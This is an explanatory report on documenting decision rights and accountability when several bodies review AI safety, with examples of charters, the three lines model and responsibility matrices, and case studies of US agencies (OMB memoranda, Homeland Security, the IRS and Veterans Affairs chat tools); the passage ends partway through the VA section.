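# Documenting who is accountable when several bodies inside an organisation review AI safety

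## What is written down when several bodies review AI safety

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually ask more than one group whether a system is safe. A government department may have an AI governance board, a working group on high-risk uses and a chief AI officer. An AI company may have a safety committee, an executive who signs off releases and a committee of its board of directors. Each group may or may not have a document that sets out whether it can examine, advise on, approve or stop a system. Different people write these documents at different times, so they may not be consistent with one another.

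Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model. A product team builds the model, tests it and proposes a release date. A safety committee, with staff from several departments, reads the test results. A responsible officer, an executive whose job is to apply the company's safety policy, signs the release. A committee of the board of directors receives a report every quarter. If the safety committee finds that the model gives dangerous answers to questions about poisons and wants a month to fix it, these roles don't make clear who can refuse the delay.

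On paper, only the officer can clearly refuse a release that the product team wants, though all four parties might well claim that power if asked. Under its founding paper, the safety committee can "advise on" releases. Under her letter of appointment, the officer can approve or refuse them. The board committee "oversees" safety, but no document explains what that includes. The product team can withdraw its own proposal, but it wants to ship.

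A *review body* is any board, committee, working group or office that examines an AI system, or a decision about one, for safety. All four bodies in the example are review bodies. A *decision right* is the documented authority to approve, refuse, pause or reverse something. A person can hold one of these powers without the others. For example, the officer who can refuse a release may have no authority to withdraw a model that customers already use. The safety committee is an *advisory body* because it can recommend but not decide. A *reporting line* runs from a review body or officer to the person or body they answer to. It matters a good deal whether the officer answers to the chief executive, to the board or to the head of product, whose targets depend on the release. *Escalation* is the documented route for moving a dispute or a risk to a higher authority. In the example, the safety committee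 has no such route if the officer overrules it.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sharply between stopping a system and recommending that somebody stop it. It defines control as more than the ability to warn, audit or publish a report. By that definition the safety committee has no control, which seems a little severe. The paper also holds that the most informative measure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to use a stop. An advisory body can do well on that measure if the officer listens to it, but only a record of past decisions can show whether she does.

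When several bodies review AI safety, a common defect is *overlap*, where two or more bodies hold the same decision right or each believes it does. For example, the chair of the safety committee may think that an objection blocks the release until the committee withdraws it, while the officer thinks she is free to weigh the objection and go ahead. They will probably discover this disagreement just before a launch. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines overlap more broadly, as several agencies or programmes having similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Two bodies can overlap in GAO's sense while holding distinct decision rights.

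A *gap* is a decision for which no body holds the decision right. In the example, every document concerns the release, and none names a person who may withdraw the model a week later. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a gap that companies may easily miss. An organisation can carefully document and audit its human approvals and still leave the configuration of its AI agents to vendors' defaults and individual engineers. These agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, then act within limits that nobody with authority chose.

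### The decision record

A *decision record* is dated evidence of who decided what, on which information and with what dissent. Rosenbacke and colleagues want it to show where the evidence came from, who raised which objections in advance, who took the decision, whether anyone could still halt or reverse it, and what followed. All but the last should be written down before anyone acts. If someone adds the safety committee's objection after the release, the record shows that somebody objected but not whether the objection could have changed anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the record to cover earlier choices that made the release hard to refuse, such as which evaluations the staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor.

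The paper insists that each decision have a named owner, but argues that naming one serves no real purpose if the record cannot lead to correction or sanction. It also warns that judging people by outcomes can encourage them to avoid hard cases, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. It recommends instead judging whether the decision owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. It would keep challengers' names out of the public summary so that junior employees can object safely. The paper argues from historical parallels and does not test whether AI companies that keep such records make better decisions.

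Without records, an outsider cannot tell whether a committee affects decisions. According to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, the main weakness of governance bodies is that a committee may exist and meet without one recorded instance of changing a deployment decision.

### The instruments

A decision right is only as strong as the document that grants it. Six kinds of document grant most decision rights, and the table lists them from strongest to weakest.

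| Instrument | Who signs it | Whom it binds | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature passes it; a head of state or government usually signs it | Everyone within its scope, including the heads of organisations | The legislature amends or repeals it; a court may strike it down |
| Directive | The head of a department or agency, or a deputy with delegated authority | Every unit under the authority that issued it | The issuing office, or one above it, revises or cancels it |
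| Board resolution | The directors vote, and the minutes record the vote | Management and the committees that the board created | The board votes again |
| Charter | The official or board that creates the body | The body itself, and others only as far as the signatory's authority reaches | The signatory amends it |
| Memorandum between units | The heads of the units concerned | Those units, with no one to enforce it except a superior they share | The signatories agree on a new text, or one of them withdraws |
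| Informal arrangement | Nobody | Nobody | People change their habits, or leave |

The order is rough. Directives belong mostly to government and board resolutions to companies, so the two rarely compete. A charter sets out one body's purpose, members and powers, and its force depends heavily on who approves it. If the full board adopts the safety committee's charter by resolution, the charter binds the chief executive. If the head of safety signs it instead, it does not bind a product team that answers to a different executive, so the committee cannot use it to block that team's releases, even if the text says it can block any release.

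Titles can mislead too. A memorandum from a superior to subordinates works as a directive, whatever its heading. A memorandum of understanding between two equal offices lasts as long as both want it to. A *frontier safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy on the risk levels of its models and the safeguards each level requires. Its strength inside the company depends on who may amend it and who may grant exceptions, so it has no fixed place in this hierarchy of documents.

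Charters and policies also divide the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assigns the charter to a board or governance council, which sets the thresholds, either the value above which somebody must review an action or the autonomy that an AI agent may have for a class of tasks. An AI governance officer and the heads of the business functions then turn those limits into working policy. This works only if the officer cannot change a threshold by editing the policy, so a careful charter states which thresholds only the council can change.

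Organisations can also make commitments to outsiders. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three steps: a laboratory publishes who holds each power, a contract gives an outsider the power to order a stop, and a law requires the arrangement to stay in place. They argue for starting with publication because a company can do it quickly and alone, though the company can also reverse it alone by publishing something different.

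Any document that assigns authority can be valid but out of date. *The Authority Resolution Framework* expects regulators and auditors to ask whether the authority behind a decision was properly constituted, documented and current at the moment of action. An officer who approves a release under a letter of appointment that a reorganisation has made obsolete does not have current authority, even if everyone in the organisation regards her as the right person.

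### The three lines model

Formal documents set out who may decide. The *three lines model*, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for internal auditors, divides the work around a decision. The first line is the operational managers, who run the product and own and manage its risks. The second line is specialist staff who monitor and challenge those managers. The third line, internal audit, independently checks the work of both and reports to the board, which sits above all three.

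In the invented company, the product team is the first line and the safety committee belongs to the second. The officer is harder to place because she does second-line work when she questions the product team's tests but takes a management decision when she signs the release. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, makes the same distinction for legal teams, which count as first line if they are responsible for ensuring compliance and as second line if they only advise. The IIA's 2020 version of the model allows such mixtures because it treats the lines as roles and lets one person hold several. It is stricter about audit, requiring that the board hire and dismiss the chief auditor and that internal auditors not give assurance on activities for which they were recently responsible. An internal auditor with a vote on the safety committee could therefore not give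 assurance on the committee's decisions.

According to the 2020 paper, second-line staff remain part of management whoever they report to, so they are never fully independent of it. A safety officer who answers directly to the board gains protection from the head of product but still needs somebody else to check her work.

The IIA has since rewritten the Three Lines Model, and its *Statements of Position* page dates the new text to 8 July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure intact, with more on coordination and overlapping responsibilities. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, argues that the definition of the second line now covers too many functions to distinguish between them. An information security department, for example, runs its own controls and also challenges other people's. Marks treats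 the phrase about expertise, support, monitoring and challenge as new, although the 2020 paper already used it, but his objection still holds. A reader who sees "second line" beside a committee's name learns very little about what the committee may do.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. He cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries in which 75% said their organisation followed it, but he considers this popularity only weak evidence in its favour, because organisations may follow it only because they stick with earlier choices. He still thinks the model would help AI companies find gaps in their coverage of risks. In his view, one of the best arguments for it is that internal auditors could discover risk practices that fail in use. They would also give part-time directors a source of information that the executives do not control.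 Like the model, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) calls for separation of roles. It recommends that organisations define the roles of boards, advisory committees and audit functions, and manage development separately from testing.

### One accountable holder for each decision

A *responsibility matrix* is more exact than the three lines, because it goes decision by decision. Each row is a decision and each column a person or body. The cells hold letters: R for those who do the work, A for the one who is accountable for the result, C for those whom the others must consult and I for those whom they must inform. People often call it a RACI matrix. A version for the invented company might look like this:

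| Decision | Product team | Safety committee | Responsible officer | Board committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse a release | R | C | A | I | – |
| Pause a released model | R | I | A | I | – |
| Overrule the officer | C | C | C | A, R | – |
| Check records against practice | C | C | C | I | A, R |

The main rule of the matrix is that every row must have exactly one A, so a row with none is a gap and a row with two is an overlap. The reason is familiar in risk management. Schuett quotes two scholars of the three lines model, who write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". For the same reason, he advises against splitting the final responsibility for AI risk between executives, because that dilutes it.

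The row for overruling the officer marks a committee as accountable (A). Rosenbacke and colleagues would object, since they want a person who can be asked afterwards to explain the decision. But boards decide by collective vote, so attributing the whole decision to the chair would be inaccurate. A workable compromise is for the committee to hold the right to overrule, with each member's vote recorded by name.

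*HADA* (2025), a proposed design for keeping software agents in line with an organisation's aims, includes a worked matrix for an AI tool that decides on bank loans. The software decides individual loans, and a business manager is accountable for the outcomes. The same manager approves the tool's deployment and is accountable for that approval. The data scientist advises on it, while the chief credit officer, the audit manager and the manager for values and ethics are only informed. The matrix follows the rule that each task has exactly one accountable person, but it gives no one other than the approving manager a stated power to stop the tool, so the rule alone does not ensure that anyone else can intervene.

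In a responsibility matrix, the letter C, for "consulted", can mark both a committee whose objection stops a release and one whose objections are ignored, so a matrix for safety decisions needs an extra mark or note for anyone with the right to refuse. The matrix only summarises rights that a signed document has to confer, and a good one cites that document in each row. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends that organisations settle the matrix before deployment, with named owners for approval, audit and incident response, rather than reconstruct it after an incident.

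### When several bodies can refuse

One holder can be accountable for an approval while several bodies have the right to refuse it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. This overlap is deliberate, and the question is whether it catches more faults.

An invented calculation shows how it can go either way. Suppose that the product team, the safety committee and the officer may each refuse a release, and that each, working carefully, catches 70% of serious faults and misses 30%. If their misses are independent of one another, a fault gets through only when all three miss it:

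0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that each relies on the others. The product team tests less because a committee will look at the model anyway, the committee assumes that the officer's staff will test it again, and the officer sees that two groups have already passed it. Each now catches only 35% and misses 65%:

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.27, or about 27%.

One careful reviewer would have missed 30%, so the company pays for three reviews and gets about as much protection as that one reviewer would provide. If each of the three caught less than about 33%, together they would do worse than the single careful reviewer.

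The numbers are illustrative. Schuett describes how two teams can each wrongly assume that the other is covering a risk, but he acknowledges that there seems to be no public data on how often such gaps cause incidents at AI companies.

The multiplication also assumes that the reviews are independent, which can easily be untrue even when every reviewer is careful. If all three reviewers read the same test report from the product team, a fault missing from the report escapes them all, and three careful reviews may catch no more than one would. Schuett discusses a similar criticism of the three lines model, that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

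Refusal rights can also block sound releases. If each of the three wrongly objects to 10% of sound releases, again independently, then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of sound releases receive at least one mistaken refusal. That is a serious drawback for a minor update. Schuett would accept it for catastrophic risks, and he advises companies to err strictly on the side of too much coverage.

So an organisation should study an overlap before abolishing it. GAO has its analysts identify the overlap, assess and validate its effects, and only then look for ways to reduce it or manage it better. The invented company could manage its overlap better with a modest change. All three reviewers could keep their right to refuse, provided that a document states which faults each must look for and which evidence each must examine first-hand.

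## US civilian agencies: Homeland Security and the tax service

US civilian agencies write their AI charters and policies under a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the President's executive office that sets rules for how the government runs itself. The current memorandum is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. OMB's director signed it on 3 April 2025 and addressed it to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators. Agencies must follow it. It replaced M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Biden administration issued in 2024.

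Acts of Congress from 2020 and 2022 require OMB to issue guidance of this kind, so the memorandum lost only one of its three legal sources when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) call such memoranda "intermediate instruments", meaning documents that turn the broad principles of an executive order into requirements specific enough to follow and general enough to suit many agencies. They find that the governance structure largely survived the change of administration. Friedler contributed to the first memorandum, so she has some interest in its survival, but the two texts mostly support this finding, except on who holds which right.

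The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a taxpayer or job applicant cannot enforce it against an agency. It also does not cover AI in national security systems, which fall under other policies, including the Pentagon's own directive.

### The chief AI officer and the board

OMB requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, who advises the agency head on AI, keeps the *inventory* of the agency's AI uses and oversees compliance with the rules on risk. The same official must also promote the use of AI across the agency.

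In 2024 OMB gave the officer primary responsibility, on behalf of the agency head, for carrying out the memorandum. In the large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, AI also had to be a primary part of the officer's job, as distinct from data or IT in general. The 2025 text contains neither provision. The officer's duties to run a risk programme and conduct risk assessments mostly became duties to set up processes. OMB also dropped the officer's part in evaluating authorisations to operate, the security approvals that agencies give their information systems. The AI review and the security approval are now separate processes for the same system, and each agency has to work out how they fit together.

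Neither memorandum specifies who the officer reports to. In the 2024 text's passage on reporting structure, OMB asked only that the officer have the necessary authority and rank high enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary, an agency's second-in-command. The 2025 text keeps that test. An agency could probably place the officer two levels down, under the head of IT, and still comply if the officer sees the deputy secretary often enough.

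Each large agency must also have an AI governance board, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. In 2024 the deputy secretary or an equivalent had to chair it, could not delegate the role, and had to attend a full meeting at least twice a year. In 2025 OMB still required a chair of that rank but set no minimum number of meetings. It also shortened the list of offices that must always have a seat. Privacy, civil rights, legal counsel and cybersecurity stayed on the list, procurement and human capital now attend only when relevant, and equity is no longer included.

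OMB wants the board to "coordinate and govern" issues related to AI, but neither memorandum gives it the right to approve or refuse a particular system. Each agency therefore has to settle in its charter whether the board decides or only advises. Agencies may also give the work to an existing board, whose charter may not mention AI.

### High-impact AI and who decides about it

The strictest rules apply to *high-impact AI*. OMB defines it as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

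- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources

The 2024 memorandum had two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting", which were later merged. Friedler and Selbst judge that the merged category covers largely the same systems. However, OMB removed some uses from the list of those that agencies must presume are covered, including the protection of election systems and a wide range of uses in education.

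Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a human review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. They had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any use that does not comply.

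The 2025 memorandum spreads the decisions among several people:

| Decision | Who holds it | What must be in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a use on the presumed list as not high-impact | "An appropriate agency official"; the chief AI officer may reverse it | Notice to the chief AI officer and a public summary |
| Accept the risk of a high-impact use | A trained official at the "lowest appropriate level" | A signature on the impact assessment, with the independent reviewer's comments |
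| Waive a minimum practice | The chief AI officer, who may not delegate the power | A written determination, a report to OMB within 30 days, a yearly certification and a public summary |
| Run a small pilot without the minimum practices | The chief AI officer | A certification that the agency tracks centrally |
| Stop a use that breaks the rules | The agency and its chief AI officer | A plan for stopping; no record of the decision itself |

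The second row comes close to a proper decision record. The independent reviewer must work for the agency and must not have helped develop the system, and the reviewer's comments must reach the person who signs. But that person can sign despite an objection, because the reviewer only advises and OMB sets out no escalation route. OMB also encourages agencies to have the person accountable for the mission outcome sign. In the three lines model, that person is a first-line manager who wants the system to run.

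The last row is weaker because OMB orders non-compliant uses to stop without naming one person who must stop them. The manager who accepted the risk, the chief AI officer and the deputy secretary could each reasonably expect one of the others to act. An agency has to name that person in its own policy.

The first row probably matters most, since it determines whether the other rules apply. A use on the presumed list counts as high-impact only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision, so an official who concludes that a tool merely assists also takes it off the list, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did with its hospital chat tools.

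Pre-employment screening for federal jobs is on OMB's list of AI uses presumed to be high-impact. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued a memorandum on AI in hiring that still applied the standard in M-25-21. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally does not count the AI as a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides from it. If officials only ratify the AI's output, the use is high-impact. An official must document each finding that a use is not high-impact for the chief AI officer. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) treats the memorandum as a loosening, which it surely is for agencies that want to use AI in screening.

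OPM's test is sensible, but it makes the legal category depend on how carefully individual officials work. Suppose an AI tool summarises 400 applications and checking each summary against the file takes three minutes, or 20 hours in total. If a hurried official reads only the summaries, the use becomes high-impact, but the chief AI officer's records still list it as not high-impact. Someone would have to sample completed cases to notice the change.

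### One official with two posts

The chief AI officer alone can waive a minimum practice, so that person's other duties matter. Researchers at Stanford University studied the question for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, and published their findings in the last days of the Biden administration. They looked at 266 agencies and found that 30% had publicly named their chief AI officer, according to FedScoop's *Stanford report*. Among the large agencies, the share was 94%. Of the publicly named officers, 89% held another post.

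Thirty per cent of 266 agencies is about 80, so the 89% represents roughly 70 people. It doesn't cover the agencies that disclosed no name, though many of those are small and seem unlikely to employ a full-time chief AI officer. The study also predates M-25-21, in which OMB dropped the requirement that AI be a primary part of the job at large agencies, so there is little reason to expect double posts have become rarer.

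In a hypothetical department, one person is both chief information officer and chief AI officer. As chief information officer, she buys and runs a system that flags benefit claims for fraud, and she answers to the under secretary for management, who judges her on cost and delivery. As chief AI officer, she advises the secretary and oversees whether the system meets the minimum practices. Her staff cannot finish the impact assessment before the launch, so they ask for a waiver, and the request goes from her own office to her. She still has two reporting lines on paper, but the under secretary's view of her performance now bears on a decision that was supposed to be separate from delivery.

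The IIA's model would let one person hold both roles, but then nobody is left to challenge that person's decisions. The deputy secretary could do so as chair of the board, but may hear of the waiver only from the vice-chair, who granted it. OMB receives a report within 30 days and the public gets a summary, both after the waiver is granted. An agency could fix this by requiring in its AI policy that the deputy secretary countersign any waiver for a system that the chief AI officer's own office runs. This would not break OMB's rule against the officer delegating the waiver power downwards.

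Officials told the Stanford researchers that combining the officer's role with another post was practical, given short deadlines and small budgets. FedScoop reports that 65% of agencies requested no money specifically for AI work for 2025. Those that did requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's office, excluding the Pentagon, which requested $435 million. Officers in large agencies conceded that a full-time post would have benefits, and the researchers found that enquiries from Congress, auditors and the press could crowd out other work.

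The study also examined agencies' published plans for complying with M-24-10. Most mentioned a governance body, but only 60% reported developing internal guidance, and 33% mentioned safeguards and oversight mechanisms. Agencies had apparently set up these bodies before writing the rules they were supposed to apply. The researchers warned of "compliance theater", in which formal adherence takes precedence over substance.

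### Ten groups above the agencies

Other bodies work across the whole government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts ten executive-branch groups with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI, and 94 government-wide requirements in force in July 2025. GAO's analysts identified the groups from laws and executive orders, then described each group's role using those texts, charters, agency documents and websites. They also interviewed some officials, but OMB declined to meet them and did not respond to a request for comments on the draft.

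Sorting GAO's ten groups by founding document gives this result:

| How the group came about | Groups |
|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Office of Science and Technology Policy; AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration; National AI Initiative Office; National AI Advisory Committee |
| Executive order | National Science and Technology Council |
| White House action | Select Committee on AI |
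| Decision of the National Science and Technology Council or one of its committees | Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI; Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise |
| GAO gives a date but no document | Interagency working group on AI research and development; President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology |

Four of the ten bodies have a basis in statute, but the duties GAO lists for them are to advise, consult, coordinate and support. None of the ten can approve or stop an agency's AI system, so by this report's definitions all are advisory bodies for agency systems. The ten do not include OMB, the one office with binding authority over agencies through its memoranda, so they are not a reliable guide to who can intervene. The Chief AI Officer Council, which OMB had to convene by early July 2025, is also missing, although GAO includes the duty to convene it among the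 94 requirements.

The list has other oddities, which are common in reviews based on documents. GAO dates the AI Center of Excellence to autumn 2019 but attributes it to a 2020 act, so Congress presumably gave a legal basis to a body that already existed. The machine learning subcommittee is still responsible for bringing AI into federal efforts to increase workforce diversity, which fits poorly with the administration's other orders. Its founding documents may be out of date. GAO described the groups' purposes but did not test whether they fulfil them.

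### Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security appointed a chief AI officer, set up an AI Task Force and created multiple working groups, including an AI Policy Working Group. Its Privacy Office checks whether the department's technology complies with privacy law and policy. In early 2025 the department's Inspector General, an internal auditor with a duty to report publicly, published an audit of these arrangements. The audit is dated 30 January and contains 20 recommendations, according to *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from the American Immigration Lawyers Association.

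The Inspector General credited the department with creating the bodies and issuing policies specific to AI, but found weaknesses in how they were connected. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*, the department adopted an AI strategy in 2020 but never wrote a plan to implement it, so it lacked a means of coordinating the offices' work and properly reporting progress. Its policies were also incomplete. The Privacy Office had the right to check AI that might affect privacy or rights through a Privacy Compliance Review, its procedure for checking technology against the rules, but no document made clear when such a review was required.

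Several of the 20 recommendations concern roles and oversight. Biometric Update reports that the Inspector General asked the AI Task Force to evaluate and update the strategy, and asked the AI Policy Working Group to write a comprehensive framework for managing AI risk and revise existing policies. According to Nextgov, the Inspector General also asked the department's component agencies to adopt its common process for identifying, assessing and tracking AI uses, and asked the department to update the review process and reconsider the training and resources for AI oversight.

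Assigning each task to a particular body is good practice because it makes offices less likely to wait for one another. But the Inspector General gave long-term documents to bodies that may be temporary. A task force usually disbands when its task ends, and somebody then has to take over the strategy. A working group can draft a risk framework, but the department's components, such as the border and immigration agencies, can treat it as advice unless the Secretary or a delegate signs it as a directive.

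Biometric Update notes that the audit also found no formal process to identify, review and validate the data in the department's mandatory reports on AI. A year earlier, another auditor had found a similar problem. GAO (2024) reported that Homeland Security did not verify whether the entries in its AI inventory were really AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses listed was not. Listing a system that is not AI wastes some effort, but leaving out an AI system is more serious, because the bodies that depend on the inventory will not know to review it.

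The department agreed with all the recommendations, but agreement is weak evidence of change. In 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations on AI requirements to 19 agencies, and ten of those agencies agreed outright. By July 2025, according to GAO, three agencies had implemented four of the recommendations and the other 16 had implemented none. The requirements Homeland Security had to meet were also changing. The President had revoked Biden's executive order only days before the audit's date, and OMB replaced its memorandum about two months afterwards, so some delay in finishing policies was reasonable. The missing implementation plan is harder to excuse, since the strategy was already four years old.

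### The tax service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a bureau of the Treasury. *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), gives a more detailed account of unfinished documents. TIGTA examined the IRS's AI from July 2023 to May 2024 and reported in November 2024.

At the start of the evaluation, the IRS governed AI through a structure it had built for data. An operating model specified decision rights, and under it were a Data and Analytics Strategic Integration Board, an advisory group and several sub-councils. Here too, one person held two posts, as Chief Data and Analytics Officer and as the official responsible for AI. The IRS then began to build a separate structure for AI. In April 2024 it formed an AI Assurance Team, with experts from different parts of the service, to check that projects complied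 with policy and to tell the governance bodies whether they were ready to deploy. An Enterprise-Level AI Governance Board approved uses, which soundly separated the body that advised from the body that decided.

The documents lagged behind. By the time TIGTA reported:

- The charters of the older bodies awaited changes. In June 2023 the IRS had proposed new wording for those of the advisory group and the Data Council, among others, and the updates were still in progress.
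- The guidance on AI governance and principles was interim. The IRS issued it on 20 May 2024, with proposed additions to a new internal document.
- The new programme office, which was to provide policy and support for AI governance, had no final approval. It depended on a formal request for organisational change.
- The governance board's approval procedure was provisional. Management planned to refine it after the first round of approvals in 2024.

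So the board was approving projects under a procedure that its managers expected to revise. That is defensible for a first round if somebody records which version of the procedure applied to each approval. Without that record, an auditor two years later cannot tell whether a project skipped a step or the step did not yet exist.

The inventory caused the most trouble. The IRS reported 10 AI projects in August 2022, and the Treasury's list showed 9 in June 2023. A month later the IRS gave TIGTA a list of 33, and by February 2024 the count was 68. Project owners had classified their own work in a shared spreadsheet of 356 data projects, which the office in charge then filtered for AI terms. When TIGTA checked the 33, it removed seven that were misclassified, added two that the owners had missed, and then learned from the owners that seven more used no AI. Elsewhere the same evaluation gives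 the number of wrong entries as 16, which does not match these steps. TIGTA blames the novelty of the technology and limited guidance from central government. That seems fair, though requiring someone other than the project owner to confirm each entry would have caught most of the errors.

TIGTA's first recommendation concerned the use of public chatbots. In June 2023 the Treasury's chief information officer had emailed its bureaus to warn employees not to enter sensitive questions into ChatGPT or similar tools, and the IRS blocked 39 AI websites in response. IRS logs for the three months from the end of October 2023 showed 531 attempts to reach ChatGPT and 191 successful visits to another AI site. The security team had already identified that second site as off limits, but nobody had written the rule to block it. TIGTA asked the chief information officer to check the logs for such visits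 and keep the blocks up to date. Management agreed to issue written guidance making the cybersecurity staff responsible for reviewing the logs regularly.

The second recommendation was that the Chief Data and Analytics Officer set up the new governance structure faster. Management agreed to this too, and promised to hire staff, carry out the reorganisation once it had final approval, refine the board's procedure and update, "as needed", section 10.24.1 of the Internal Revenue Manual, the service's standing instructions to its employees. TIGTA's summary of the response gives no dates for these steps. For recommendations that remain open, TIGTA refers readers to Oversight.gov.

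Less than five months after the evaluation, OMB replaced the memorandum that the IRS had been preparing to support. The new memorandum gave agencies until late December 2025 to align their internal policies on data, IT, cybersecurity and privacy with it, so any IRS guidance written around safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI needed another revision.

In its evaluation, TIGTA asked whether the IRS used GAO's 2021 AI accountability framework, which calls on organisations to define roles and responsibilities. IRS officials replied that they did not necessarily have to follow it because GAO is part of the legislative branch. TIGTA agreed but advised the IRS to use the framework anyway.

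The IRS's own arrangements are weaker for the same reason. OMB required the Treasury to have a chief AI officer and a governance board, but did not require them of its bureaus. The IRS board's authority over the service's divisions therefore comes from charters, manual sections and reorganisation papers that the IRS signs itself. While those documents remain drafts, a division head has a reasonable case for disputing the board's refusals.

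## The Department of Veterans Affairs: chat tools in clinical use

Unlike the tax service, which was still drafting its documents when its auditors arrived, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) already had a binding directive on patient safety. Its officials still gave AI chat tools to hospital staff without involving the centre that the directive put in charge of safety programmes.

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of VA that runs its hospitals and clinics, lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patients' health information. The department built one, VA GPT, and Microsoft supplies the other, Copilot Chat. A doctor enters clinical information and a prompt, and the tool writes an answer. The doctor can use the answer to help decide on treatment or copy it into the patient's electronic record.

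VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) began a national review of the clinical use of generative AI chat tools in October 2025. Before finishing, it warned the Under Secretary for Health, who heads VHA, in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 15 January without recommendations. The full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June. The inspectors relied on policies, internal messages, minutes and interviews with leaders in VHA and in the Office of Information and Technology, which is outside VHA. They describe no case of a chat tool harming a patient and report no tests of the tools' output, so their findings concern oversight and provide little evidence of how often the tools go wrong.

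### The bodies and their powers

Two small offices coordinated VA's AI for health care in 2025. The National AI Institute, with three staff, belonged to VHA's Digital Health Office, and the chief AI officer's team belonged to the Office of Information and Technology. VA OIG found that they did this "without a formalized governance relationship". They relied on an informal arrangement between the institute's acting director and the chief AI officer, Charles Worthington.

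Worthington was also the department's chief technology officer, according to FedScoop's *Charles Worthington, top VA tech and AI official, departs agency*. The AI team answered to the chief technology officer, so one of his posts reported to the other.

Several other bodies had some claim on the subject:

| Body | Where it belongs | Role on paper | Part in the chat tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer's team | Office of Information and Technology | The officer oversees compliance with OMB's rules on AI risk | Published tips, ran a discussion site |
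| National AI Institute | VHA's Digital Health Office | A stated goal of safe and effective AI, with no stated decision right | Published tips, gave presentations, ran a second site |
| National Center for Patient Safety | VHA's quality and patient safety office | Operational oversight of patient safety programmes | None in the launch |
| VHA IT Committee | VHA | Recommends on strategic IT matters to the Healthcare Operations Council, the Governance Board and the board's Executive Committee | None that the inspectors describe |
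| AI Assessment Subcommittee | Under the IT Committee, with its own charter | The inspectors do not state its powers | Added a patient safety representative after the January memorandum |
| AI in Healthcare Workgroup | Under the IT Committee | Writes guidance on clinical use | None; the committee announced it only in January 2026 |

None of these bodies had a documented right to approve or refuse the use of a chat tool for clinical notes. The January memorandum states that VHA "authorizes" the tools for use with patient information, but it names no official who signed. VHA's programme offices and field staff could also develop or buy AI without formal approval, though they could consult the institute or the chief AI officer's team.

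Worthington, the chief AI officer, came closest to being the decision-maker, because he could overturn a classification and so could have made OMB's minimum practices compulsory for the chat tools. But he was also responsible for spreading AI through the department. He told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that every VA employee now had a secure generative AI tool and that users reported saving over two hours a week, according to FedScoop.

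The IT Committee is an advisory body. The three bodies it advises presumably make the decisions, but the inspectors do not indicate that the chat tools ever reached those bodies. One of the three, the Governance Board, has its own directive. The Assessment Subcommittee has a charter, but the partnership that brought the tools to clinicians had no document at all. Neither of the auditor's texts mentions the department-wide AI governance board that OMB requires of large agencies, so it is unclear whether that board examined the tools.

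### Why the directive did not prevent this

VHA issued Directive 1050.01(1), *VHA Quality and Patient Safety Programs*, in March 2023 and amended it a year later. It makes the Office of Quality Management and the National Center for Patient Safety responsible for establishing VHA's quality and patient safety programmes and for their "operational oversight". According to VHA's *Directives*, the official list, it is not due for renewal until March 2028. The centre therefore had current, formal authority when the chat tools spread.

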